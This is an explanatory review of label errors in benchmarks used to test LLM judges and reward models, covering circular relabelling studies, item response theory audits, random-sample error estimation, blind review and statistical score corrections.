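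On GrayFacts, o1 scored only 9.4, below MiniCheck (30.9) and Llama 3.1 8B (13.5), although it is a much stronger model. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in subtly different ways. Such differences would push scores towards the level of guessing, but guessing would have scored far higher than 9.4.

The way the researchers selected the items is a better explanation. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model's answer contradicted its label, so a judge that usually gives the same answers as those models will be marked wrong on most of GrayFacts. Removing the items therefore raises that judge's score the most. Leaving out items with no clear answer makes sense, but equally debatable items stayed in the test if all four models' answers matched the label.

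### Did the models choose their own answer key?

In each of these studies, the models' outputs determined which labels people rechecked. This gives those models an advantage even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

Suppose judges A and B are each right on 90% of 1,000 items, 10% of the labels are wrong, and all the mistakes are independent. Both judges have a measured accuracy of 82%. Perfect reviewers then recheck every label that A disagrees with. They correct 90 of the 100 wrong labels but don't check the other ten, because A gave the same wrong answer. A's measured accuracy is now 91.0% and B's is 89.2%, although the two judges are equally accurate.

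An advantage of 1.8 points is small compared with the 10 points that GPT-4 gained in Nahum's study. GPT-4o and the Mistral models, which did none of the flagging, also gained 6 to 9 points, so most of the rise is probably real. The advantage would be larger if the ensemble shared more mistakes with the original raters, and even 1.8 points could change the ranking of judges with similar scores.

Reviewers who can see a model's answer may also defer to it, as the parser and crowdworker experiments showed. Some of the studies guard against these problems better than others.

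| Study | Could reviewers see the models' answers? | Did reviewers recheck unflagged items? | Did the flagging models appear in the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues | Yes, with explanations | Not in the main study | No |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Yes, with explanations | No | Yes |

Nahum's corrections are the most trustworthy because the experts worked blind. The paper reports that they labelled 222 items, but its percentages imply that only 182 were in dispute. It doesn't explain the other 40, which could have served as a control if they were undisputed.

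Seo's reviewers judged the model's explanation instead of labelling the item from scratch, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help, though not to trust it fully. Leaving the four flagging models out of the ranking was sensible but probably changed little, because other models answer in similar ways. On the 11 benchmarks the paper groups together, the flagging models gained 8.1 points on average from the relabelling, and the eight other general-purpose models gained 7.2. The gains could be similar because the labels became more accurate, or because the models share tendencies that the reviewers accepted.

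The same doubt affects ClearCheck, a model that Seo and colleagues trained on answers and explanations from Llama 3.1 405B, one of the four flagging models. ClearCheck scored 73.6 on the original labels, against 73.4 for MiniCheck, and 83.8 on ClearFacts, against 81.2. ClearCheck may really be better, with its lead hidden by errors in the original labels, but it may also have gained because Llama's flags helped determine which labels were changed.

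In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did check some of the labels that their model had accepted. They were revising the test portion of RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. A model disputed 1,546 of the 2,675 original annotations, and two authors reviewed those. The team also checked a random sample of 70 undisputed annotations and found over 98% correct, so at most one was wrong. With such a small sample, the true error rate among undisputed annotations could still be as high as 8%.

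The revised annotations contain 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported content as the originals. An earlier revision of 408 RAGTruth answers, which Yu and colleagues also describe, raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Annotators also tended to miss errors in other summary data. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reviewed errors that a model had suggested, and the total rose from 1,627 to 2,131. When the reviewers annotated 150 examples twice, their decisions agreed 88% of the time, though they could have been consistently too generous.

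Raters miss some errors, but a judge can still be wrong when it flags an answer they passed. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ran three judges on 176 RAGTruth answers that the original raters had marked as clean. A Qwen model flagged unsupported content in 74% of them, a Llama model in 78% and a Gemma model in 98%. The paper acknowledges that its data can't show how many of these flags were errors the raters had missed. The Gemma model may have caught real errors, but a judge that flags nearly every answer, whether or not it contains an error, would get the same result.

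No study here had blind reviewers relabel a random sample of all its items, including those no model had disputed. The number of mistakes that the models and the original raters share is therefore still unknown, and those mistakes are scored as correct answers for the models both before and after the labels are corrected.

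## Relabelling preference datasets used to test reward models

Unlike fact-checking data, preference data usually has no source document that can settle a disputed label. Each item pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Developers use these pairs to train and test reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn to maximise the score. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the preferred answer higher.

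In some of these datasets, people chose the preferred answer, as in PPE Preference, a set of 16,038 pairs that *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses to test agreement with human preferences. In many others, the label follows from how the builders made the pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes two examples: PPE Correctness, which takes its labels from questions with known answers, and RM-Bench, which contains pairs where small changes have introduced a factual error into one answer. If a construction rule is bad, it produces the same mistake in every pair it applies to.

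### Items that better models get wrong

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four test reward models and judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests of science (GPQA Diamond) and mathematics (versions of MATH and GSM8K). The researchers collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, including six reward models.

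Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. It assigns each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses them to predict who will answer correctly. Stronger students do better than weaker ones on a sound question, so if they do worse, the answer key may be wrong.

The version that Land and Bikel use gives the probability that a model's answer matches the label as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

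Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the probability of matching the label changes with θ near b. A very weak model matches the label with probability c and a very strong one with probability d, which should be close to 1 if the label is right.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items whose results fitted the overall ranking. They then fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that the curve could not fall as ability rises, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it could not rise. For each fit, they averaged the log probabilities of the models' actual results. An item's suspicion score is the average for d = 0 minus the average for d = 1, so a positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

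Suppose ten weak models have an ability of −1 and ten strong models have an ability of 1. Eight of the weak models match the label, but only two of the strong ones do.

- The falling curve can fit both groups exactly, with a probability of 0.8 for weak models and 0.2 for strong ones. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- The other curve cannot fall, so its best fit is a flat line at 0.5, and the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

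The suspicion score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, so the item is suspect. If the strong models had matched eight times and the weak ones twice, the score would be −0.19. If both groups had matched equally rarely, a flat line would fit best in both cases and the score would be 0.

The method can therefore distinguish a wrong label from a hard question, but it misses a wrong label if weak and strong models disagree with it equally often. Land and Bikel excluded 27 items on which every model except the reward models disagreed with the label, because such items don't help distinguish strong models from weak ones. They read these items themselves and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be subjective.

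### How often the flags are right

The suspicion score was positive for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a label that was wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, not counting subjective ones, 95% of the labels were wrong.

For these figures, GPT-5.4 rather than a person decided which labels were wrong, after reading arguments from models on both sides. It may share mistakes with the strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Land and Bikel did read every item outside GPQA that scored above 0.05 (522 items, by the counts in their appendix). They don't report how many of those labels they found wrong, but they say that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

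All the GPQA labels were assumed to be right, because checking the questions takes expert knowledge. Six of the 165 items still had positive scores. On these items, weaker models seem to have guessed while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong label.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a related method, which flags questions that models tend to get wrong when they do well on the rest of the test. Human experts examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. None of the nine benchmarks contains preference pairs, and some of the flaws were in the marking software, such as rejecting "$7.00" when the answer key had "$7".

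By contrast, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found few disagreements with the original labels. It had three doctoral students label each of 50 RewardBench items, drawn from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. The students' majority verdict matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time.

The strength of the models probably explains the difference. The reward models in that study had at most about 10 billion parameters, and the best scored 88% on RewardBench, so they made many genuine mistakes. Land and Bikel's panel was much stronger and gave positive scores to only 86 of about 2,650 RewardBench items. With strong models, even a simple count works well. When items were ranked by how many of the ten most capable models disagreed with the label, 91.5% of the top 200 labels were wrong, close to the 95% from the full method.

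### Rules that prefer the worse answer

RM-Bench accounts for 374 of the 522 items that Land and Bikel read. Each answer in it comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The "hard" items pair a concise preferred answer with a formatted rejected one, to test whether presentation sways a reward model. Among the chat items, 32% of the hard ones had a positive suspicion score, compared with 13% of the normal ones and 15% of the easy ones.

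Some of the concise answers are too short to be useful. In one example, the task is to write a program that finds the elements two arrays share. The preferred answer restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected one has working code.

Other rules fail in different ways.

| Why the benchmark prefers the answer | A case where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| It came from a model with a higher win rate (RewardBench) | The prompt asks for a mountaineer's feelings on Everest, and the answer opens with a disclaimer that an AI has no emotions |
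| GPT-4 gave it a higher score (RewardBench) | The answer states that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan |
| It passed automatic tests (RM-Bench) | The code should return two counts but returns only the second |
| It matched an answer key (JudgeBench) | The key gives the length of a falling object's path as 198.7 metres, but the correct length is 209.1 |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) warns that GPT-4's labels bias RewardBench towards reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4, since these models are likely to make the same mistakes.

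JudgeBench copied the wrong path length from the answer key of another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The original problem had the right answer, but the key changed when MMLU-Pro made the problem multiple-choice. The answer that JudgeBench labels as rejected, 202.7 metres, is also wrong, so reversing the label wouldn't correct the error.

Some flagged items have no best answer at all. One asks for an environmental charity's slogan, and both answers are reasonable.

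### A reward model that agrees with suspected wrong labels

Land and Bikel also found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label on 78% of preference items with a suspicion score above 0.05, compared with 38% for its peers. On the multiple-choice tests, reward models showed no unusual agreement with suspect labels.

A good judge should reject most wrong labels, so this result suggests that the model learned something other than which answers are better. Test items or their sources may have ended up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. The developers trained this model on 40 million pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same material. Another possible explanation is over-optimisation. Developers who keep choosing the training data and model versions that do best on a public benchmark will tend to select versions that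 reproduce its errors, even if no test item enters training.

The model may also have learned RM-Bench's rule without seeing its items. About three quarters of the preference items above the threshold come from RM-Bench. RM-Bench is designed to favour reward models that ignore length and formatting, and such a model might choose many of the concise answers that other models reject. The small classifier in Nahum and colleagues' study seems to have learned its raters' mistakes similarly.

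Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because the developers have not released the training data, and they treat the high agreement as a reason to investigate. New items built by the same rules would help distinguish a model that had memorised the test from one that had learned the rules. The first should agree with fewer of the new wrong labels, while the second should agree about as often as before.

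The advantage has little effect on overall accuracy. About 500 of the 14,600 preference items score above 0.05, so an extra 40 points of agreement on them adds about 1.4 points to the total. That could still change which of two closely matched reward models ranks higher.

### Auditing labels that people gave

HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies, in conversations about helpfulness and avoiding harm. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the dataset's test split of 8,552 pairs by comparing each label with the labels on similar conversations.

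1. For each pair, they found the 15 most similar conversations.
2. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the pair and estimated how likely the human's choice was. It then made 15 more estimates, each time with one of the similar conversations and its label as an example.
3. They averaged the changes in these estimates and compared the result with the same average for neighbouring pairs. They flagged the 450 most extreme pairs, in both directions.

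If the model assigns the human's choice a much lower probability with the examples than without them, the label probably conflicts with how people labelled similar conversations. In the pairs where the examples raise that probability most, the choice usually had a very low probability without them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each flagged pair alongside the similar conversation that had most lowered the estimate, and decided whether either label was wrong. It judged 31.5% of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 18.4% of the labels on randomly chosen pairs. It found 191 errors in total, including wrong labels on the similar conversations.

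Some labelling errors are obvious. In one conversation, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The human rater preferred a reply that suggests trying to drive first as a test over one that recommends a bus or taxi.

The 18.4% error rate among random pairs matters more than the number of errors found. If it holds for the whole test split, nearly 1,600 labels are wrong, and the flagged pairs contain only about 140 of them. A Qwen model trained on this dataset agreed with 68.5% of the test labels. If 18.4% of the labels were wrong and the label errors were independent of the model's errors, the model's true accuracy would be about 79%.

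Correcting only the 191 errors has a much smaller effect. Song and colleagues reversed 142 of the labels and removed the other 49 pairs, which raised the model's accuracy to 69.2%. They also tested three versions of the model trained on cleaned data. All four versions gained 0.7 to 0.9 points in accuracy, and their ranking did not change.

### Three models that disagree about what is wrong

All these estimates depend on Gemini's verdicts, which were not checked against new human labels. Song and colleagues therefore gave the flagged pairs and their neighbours to two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of cases, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three gave the same verdict in only 48% of cases.

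If three models output "wrong" at random at these rates, all three would agree 33% of the time. The 48% implies that pairs of models agree in about 65% of cases on average, compared with 56% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.22.

Differences in how strict the models are before calling a label wrong can't be the main reason they disagree, although Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to this. If the models differed only in strictness, Llama and Gemini would also reject every label that Claude rejected. All three would then agree in 87% of cases, calling the label wrong in 25.2% and not wrong in 61.6%. The models must also disagree about which labels are wrong.

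The three models unanimously confirmed only 38 errors, which are the safest to correct. On these, three other models chose the human-rejected reply 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% on the full test split. Even this agreement may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

The training data gives some further evidence that many of the errors are real. Gemini also judged labels in the training split, and a Qwen model trained on those labels agreed with only 41% of the ones Gemini had called wrong, compared with 71% of a clean sample. So a model can train on wrong labels without learning to reproduce them, probably because these errors follow no consistent pattern. This makes Skywork's 78% agreement more unusual, and suggests either that it had heavier exposure to the test material or that the errors were regular enough to learn.

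### What makes a preference wrong

Gemini's instructions were to call a label wrong only if the preferred reply was "fundamentally inferior", and to ignore matters of taste. The instructions also ranked avoiding harm above being helpful. If the human raters did not have the same priority, some of the labels that Gemini rejected may be reasonable by the raters' own priorities.

A rater who prefers the plainer of two slogans has made no mistake, but one who prefers dangerous advice about drink-driving probably has, and would likely change the label once someone pointed out the danger. Many preferences fall between these cases. For example, when one reply is more accurate and the other more complete, the better choice depends on how much weight the guidelines give to accuracy and completeness.

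A label assigned by a construction rule needs two checks, one that it follows the rule and one that the rule picks the better answer. The one-sentence "program" in RM-Bench contains no factual error, so it may well follow the rule, but it is still the worse answer for someone who wants code. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists this kind of fault, in which an item tests a skill other than the intended one, among the ways an item can be bad. Land and Bikel also told their models to reward "level of detail", among other qualities, so a model that rejected a very short answer was following its instructions.

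In some pairs, neither answer should be preferred. In one RM-Bench item, the task is to write 0.72666… as a fraction, which is 109/150. The preferred answer is 242/333 and the rejected one is 8/11. Land and Bikel call the label wrong because the rejected answer contains fewer mistakes, but 242/333 is closer to the correct value. Reversing the label would replace one arbitrary choice with another, so dropping the item would be better.

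## How to audit and correct human labels

An audit of human labels should show how many are wrong and which ones. Checking a random sample shows how many, but it finds few errors for the effort. A targeted search finds more errors but makes them look far more common than they are. Auditors therefore need both, and should start with some quick checks that need no expert.

### Keep every rater's labels and check them by program

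An auditor needs each rater's original labels as well as the final gold label. Once software has merged the ratings, the auditor can't tell whether eighteen marks on one sentence came from one careless rater or from several careful ones.

Records of annotators' first answers are easy to lose. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had to piece together the first answers from a project on exam questions using several archived exports, and some completed records were still marked "pending".

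With the raw labels in hand, a short program can look for several kinds of fault:

- The marked words don't match the text at the recorded position, or they cover only part of a word, like "don" in "don't".
- A segment has more marks from one rater than the guidelines allow, or a score outside the scale.
- One rater has marked the same words twice.
- A rater has given the same score to a long run of different texts.
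- When two raters disagree, the final label almost always copies the same one.

The last check would have caught the software default that kept one annotator's labels in the personal-data benchmark. It makes sense to run these checks first, because fixing one script can correct thousands of labels, and experts should not spend time on faults a program can find.

### Estimate the error rate from a random sample

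The auditor then draws items at random from the whole dataset and has careful reviewers relabel them. If 40 of 400 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. Its standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 0.015, and the 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Narrowing the margin to 1 percentage point would require relabeling about 3,500 items.

For translation, the sample should consist of segments rather than existing error marks. A reviewer who only checks existing marks can find the false ones but not the errors the first rater missed.

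The direction of the errors also matters. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners may receive payments that depend on biodiversity. The submitted species labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them. Labelling cattle as lions adds a rare species and raises the score a lot, while confusing two common species hardly changes it. Errors that raters miss and errors they mark where there are none also distort a judge's score in different ways, so the auditor should count them separately.

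Reviewers can check a larger share of suspicious items and still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate, as long as they know each item's chance of selection. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 translations. Reviewers check 50 flagged items and find 30 wrong labels, then check 50 unflagged items and find 2. In total, 32% of the checked labels are wrong, but this overstates the error rate because flagged items make up half the sample and only a tenth of the data. Weighting each group by its share of the data gives an estimated error rate of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4% = 9.6%.

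Lin and colleagues refine this idea. After each review, their program predicts which groups have the most remaining uncertainty, samples them more often, and weights the results to compensate. On 33,403 wildlife labels, it typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 points. The usual formula for a random sample, which relies on an approximation, needed 1,481, and two methods with strict guarantees needed more than 4,000.

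Their guarantee also holds no matter when the auditor decides to stop. An ordinary margin of error is unreliable if the auditor checks the result after every item and stops when it seems good enough, because the result will sometimes look good by chance.

### Search for wrong labels separately

If 10% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 are wrong, auditors who check a random sample of 400 will find about 40 of the errors and miss about 960. To find more, they need signs that a particular label may be wrong, such as disagreement between raters, a conflicting answer from a strong model, or a result from the item response method that Land and Bikel used.

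*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that the error rate among flagged items can greatly overstate the rate for the whole dataset. The study uses ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled with the objects they show. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice since its release, and according to the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo picked out the 1,892 images that 66 image classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, more than five times the overall rate.

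The rate is so high because 66 classifiers often all disagree with a wrong label but rarely all disagree with a correct one. But these images have only about 1,100 of the roughly 5,400 wrong labels in the set, so the number of errors among flagged items is also a poor estimate of the total.

Some developers build hard benchmarks by keeping only the items that models fail, which also collects label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. ImageNet-A was also built this way, but its error rate is about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. People selected clear images of single objects from those the models had failed on, which probably removed many of the errors.

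Flags also vary in how often they are right. Land and Bikel's were right far more often than those in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). That paper examines tests of cybersecurity knowledge and flags a question when at least half of the models choose the same answer other than the gold one. An automatic check of about 1,000 flagged questions against official sources found that 23.8% of the gold labels were wrong and 65.4% were right. Replacing every flagged label with the models' answer would therefore have introduced more errors than it removed.

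### Review items blind and include controls

Reviewers should see the text and the guidelines, but not the original label, the models' answers or the reason for choosing the item. Flagged items should be mixed with unflagged ones, because reviewers who know that every item is in dispute may expect an error.

Checking unflagged items also reveals wrong or subjective labels that the flags missed. In Land and Bikel's sample of unflagged items, 3% had such labels. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 20,100 unflagged items, they contain about 600 such labels, nearly as many as the 700 or so among the flagged items.

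*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful review of this kind, though it did not include unflagged items as controls. In the benchmark, a system must choose which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses. Models flagged 363 of the 4,917 items, and three professional lexicographers then chose a sense for each one. They worked separately and did not know the original label or which sense the models preferred. Under a rule fixed in advance, any sense that at least two reviewers chose became the label. This changed 211 labels. The researchers removed another 56 items because at least two reviewers found no usable answer or all three chose different senses.

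In one item, the original label for "the past week" was the sense "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday". All three reviewers chose the sense that covers any seven days.

The blinding was incomplete because the screen helped reviewers with long lists of senses by highlighting those that earlier annotators or the models had identified as plausible. The instructions said that the right sense might not be highlighted, but reviewers may still have favoured the highlighted ones.

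A reviewer's agreement with a model is weak evidence if the reviewer saw the model's answer first. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of why AI agents fail at tasks, a language model proposed a cause for each of 200 failures. The author reviewed each proposal before seeing the original label and accepted all 200. The proposals may all have been reasonable, so this result doesn't show whether the author would have caught a bad one.

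Auditors can measure how reliable reviewers are by including items with known answers. Guo had one annotator relabel images blind, including some whose correct labels were known. The annotator caught 10 of the 14 wrong labels in that group and rejected no correct ones. On the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet, the annotator judged 41% of the labels wrong. Dividing by 10/14 to allow for missed errors raises the estimate to 57%, but the plausible range is 40% to 90% because the correction is based on only 14 known errors.

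Reviewers also need a way to record that an item is ambiguous or that every available answer is wrong, because forcing them to choose hides uncertainty about the error rate. When Guo's annotator checked 200 images from ImageNet-A, 60 were unclear and 14 of the other 140 had wrong labels, which gives the 10% quoted above. The error rate for all 200 images would be 7% if all the unclear labels were right and 37% if they were all wrong.

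One reviewer is not enough to settle a disputed label. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compares three judges with a single blind annotator on 200 answers to questions about medical images, and points out that a judge may disagree with this annotator just because it applies a different standard.

### Correct, mark or drop, and report both versions

If the reviewers agree on a better label, the auditor can correct the original. Ambiguous items are best kept in a separate set, where researchers can study them without counting either answer as a mistake. If an item has no acceptable answer, the auditor should drop it.

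These changes should not overwrite the old file. Philippov and colleagues publish their corrected benchmark as a frozen version with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. They also release each reviewer's choices so that others can trace and dispute any correction.

If a corrected benchmark has no version number, readers can mistake a change in the labels for a change in the models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) corrects labels in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. Four models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and the same outputs scored substantially higher against the corrected ones. The paper also suggests that Anthropic probably used the original labels for the figures it published at the launch of a healthcare product. If so, comparing those figures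 with scores on the corrected version would make Anthropic's model look worse than it is.

Publishing scores on every version of the labels avoids this. Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers against the original labels, an earlier team's corrections and their own corrections. All scores in the table are percentages on the same 4,861 items.

| System | Original labels | Earlier corrections | New corrections |
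|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems for this task. SANDWiCH scores highest on the original labels but about 10 points below the three language models on the newest labels.

The way labels are corrected can affect measured accuracy. When Guo added newly found objects to ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers but kept the original labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Adding accepted answers can never lower a score. When Guo also removed the wrong original labels, accuracy on a slightly smaller set rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, which may be due to chance. The model gained credit for some answers but lost credit for others that had matched wrong labels.

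Even a corrected dataset contains some errors, so results should come with a sensitivity range. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* uses an audit to estimate how often each kind of label is wrong. It then randomly changes labels at those rates and recalculates the results 2,000 times.

If 10% of yes/no labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 90% of them. Correcting the wrong labels would raise its agreement to 100%, but flipping a random 10% of labels would lower it to 82%, because most of the flips would hit correct labels. The auditor should therefore estimate the error rate separately for labels that match the judge's answers and labels that don't. Comparing two judges requires a separate rate for each combination of their answers. Repeatedly flipping labels at these rates then shows how often one judge still beats the other.

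### When cleaning the labels favours a judge

Like several of the relabelled fact-checking datasets, Philippov and colleagues' benchmark is circular, because one of the models it scores was also used to choose which labels people rechecked. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 in eight configurations, and reviewers could change a label only if at least six of them disagreed with it.

They acknowledge that this gives language models a "structural tailwind". To see how much it helped GPT-5.5, they compared the models' gains from the new corrections. GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.8 and Claude Fable 5 gained 3.3, although neither of the other two had flagged any items and Claude Fable 5 came out only afterwards. GPT-5.5's advantage from choosing the items is therefore probably no more than about a point. But the top three models are within 0.7 points of each other, so even that advantage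 could decide which ranks first.

This comparison can't rule out a shared advantage for all three. If Gemini and GPT-5.5 both repeat an error in the original labels, nobody reviews the item and both are marked correct.

Models from different companies do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the gold label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli calculated how strongly each pair of models tended to err on the same items, and the average correlation was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

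9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The result would be 9 if the correlation were zero and 1 if the models always erred together. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, unanimous answers would almost never be wrong. Mixing models from different companies did not help much, as the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped either.

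Wrong gold labels can make these correlations look stronger than they are, because nine models that correctly reject a bad label all appear to make the same mistake. This may matter on RewardBench, where Kohli found an effective panel size of 1.99. The panel disagreed with only 7.3% of the RewardBench labels, and Land and Bikel's method flags about 3% of the items as suspect. Label errors are a less likely explanation for the result on the sentence task, because the effective panel size was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

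Kohli's models are no longer the strongest, but newer models can also miss the same errors. When Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check ImageNet-A, they jointly identified only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. A unanimous panel of models is therefore a poor substitute for human review, and its agreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is right.

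Benchmarks can have this circularity from the start. Kohli chose not to use RewardBench 2 because language models helped produce some of its gold labels, for example through a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on questions of fact.

A model that helps review human labels can raise its own score if it is then tested against the revised labels. Thellmann and colleagues avoided this problem in their October 2026 study by keeping two sets of labels, one from before the model's review and one from after. Three professional annotators decided whether each of 500 exam questions required cultural or regional knowledge. GPT-5.2 later flagged missing fields and possible mistakes for them to reconsider. To measure how well GPT-5.2 could label such questions itself, the researchers compared its answers with the annotators' labels from before the review. It matched the majority on 90.6% of questions.

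The earlier labels probably contain mistakes that the review corrected, so 90.6% may understate GPT-5.2's accuracy. That is a reasonable tradeoff for an independent test, and the reviewed labels are still available for other uses.

They also did not let a model break ties. On a harder question with four possible answers, the three annotators each gave a different answer for 23 items. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 83.9% without those items and 80.0% if all of them counted as errors. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the result depends on the way ties are handled.

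The random sample from the start of the audit is a further check, because models did not choose its items and people reviewed all of them. If a judge scores clearly higher on the full cleaned dataset than on this sample, the cleaning has probably favoured it. But detecting a one-point advantage would take a sample of several thousand items.

### Correct the score with statistics

Correcting every label may cost too much, but an auditor who knows the error rate can try to correct the judge's score instead. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the label errors, the formula for measured accuracy on yes/no labels can be turned around:

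true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 10% of labels wrong and a measured accuracy of 0.86, the true accuracy is (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95.

This estimate of true accuracy is imprecise because the sample of 400 put the label error rate between 7% and 13%. The true accuracy would be 0.92 at an error rate of 7% and 0.99 at 13%.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the raters do more damage. Without the assumption of independence, a measured accuracy of 0.86 could come from any true accuracy between 0.76, if the judge repeats all the raters' mistakes, and 0.96, if it shares none of them. The formula gives a possible value for 0.86, so the result doesn't signal a problem, but for a measured accuracy of 0.95 it gives 1.06, which is impossible and suggests that the judge and the raters share mistakes.

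Developers often use similar arithmetic to estimate how many of a system's outputs are faulty from a judge's verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen formula, from medical testing, uses the judge's detection and false-alarm rates on a sample that people have labelled:

faulty share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example, the judge flagged 260 of 1,000 translations, catching 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. The formula gives the correct share of faulty translations, (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20. But if the human-labelled sample had only 20 faulty translations and the judge happened to catch 15 of them, the detection rate would seem to be 75% and the estimate would rise to 0.25.

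Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which they calculate from the labelled sample. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces random error. Their method assumes the human labels are correct, so any human mistakes distort the judge's estimated error rates and everything calculated from them.

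### Combine human ratings with automatic scores

Prediction-powered estimation avoids modelling the judge's errors. Suppose translators rate 100 randomly chosen segments and prefer system A to system B by an average of 2.0 points. A metric prefers A by 3.0 points on the same segments, but by only 2.4 on 10,000 others. The 100 segments therefore seem to have been unusually kind to A, so the human figure should come down:

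estimate = 2.0 + λ × (2.4 − 3.0)

The number λ sets the weight given to the metric. The estimate is the translators' own 2.0 when λ is 0 and falls to 1.4 when λ is 1. The metric may be biased in A's favour, but the same bias affects both of its averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply this method to six WMT datasets in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They show that if the metric scores far more segments than people do, the share of human work saved is about the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the raters'. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, and so does a correlation of −0.6, because λ can be negative. A large saving therefore doesn't mean that the metric agrees with people.

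The estimate that Gao and colleagues call unbiased targets the average score that human raters would give. If A loses half a point because the raters wrongly penalise "policy rate", the estimate will include that loss no matter how many segments the metric scores. A metric that penalises the same phrase may also correlate better with the raters and appear to save more work.

Random rating errors reduce the amount of work a metric can save. If the raters' score differences have a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect metric correlates with them at √0.4 and can save only 40% of the work.

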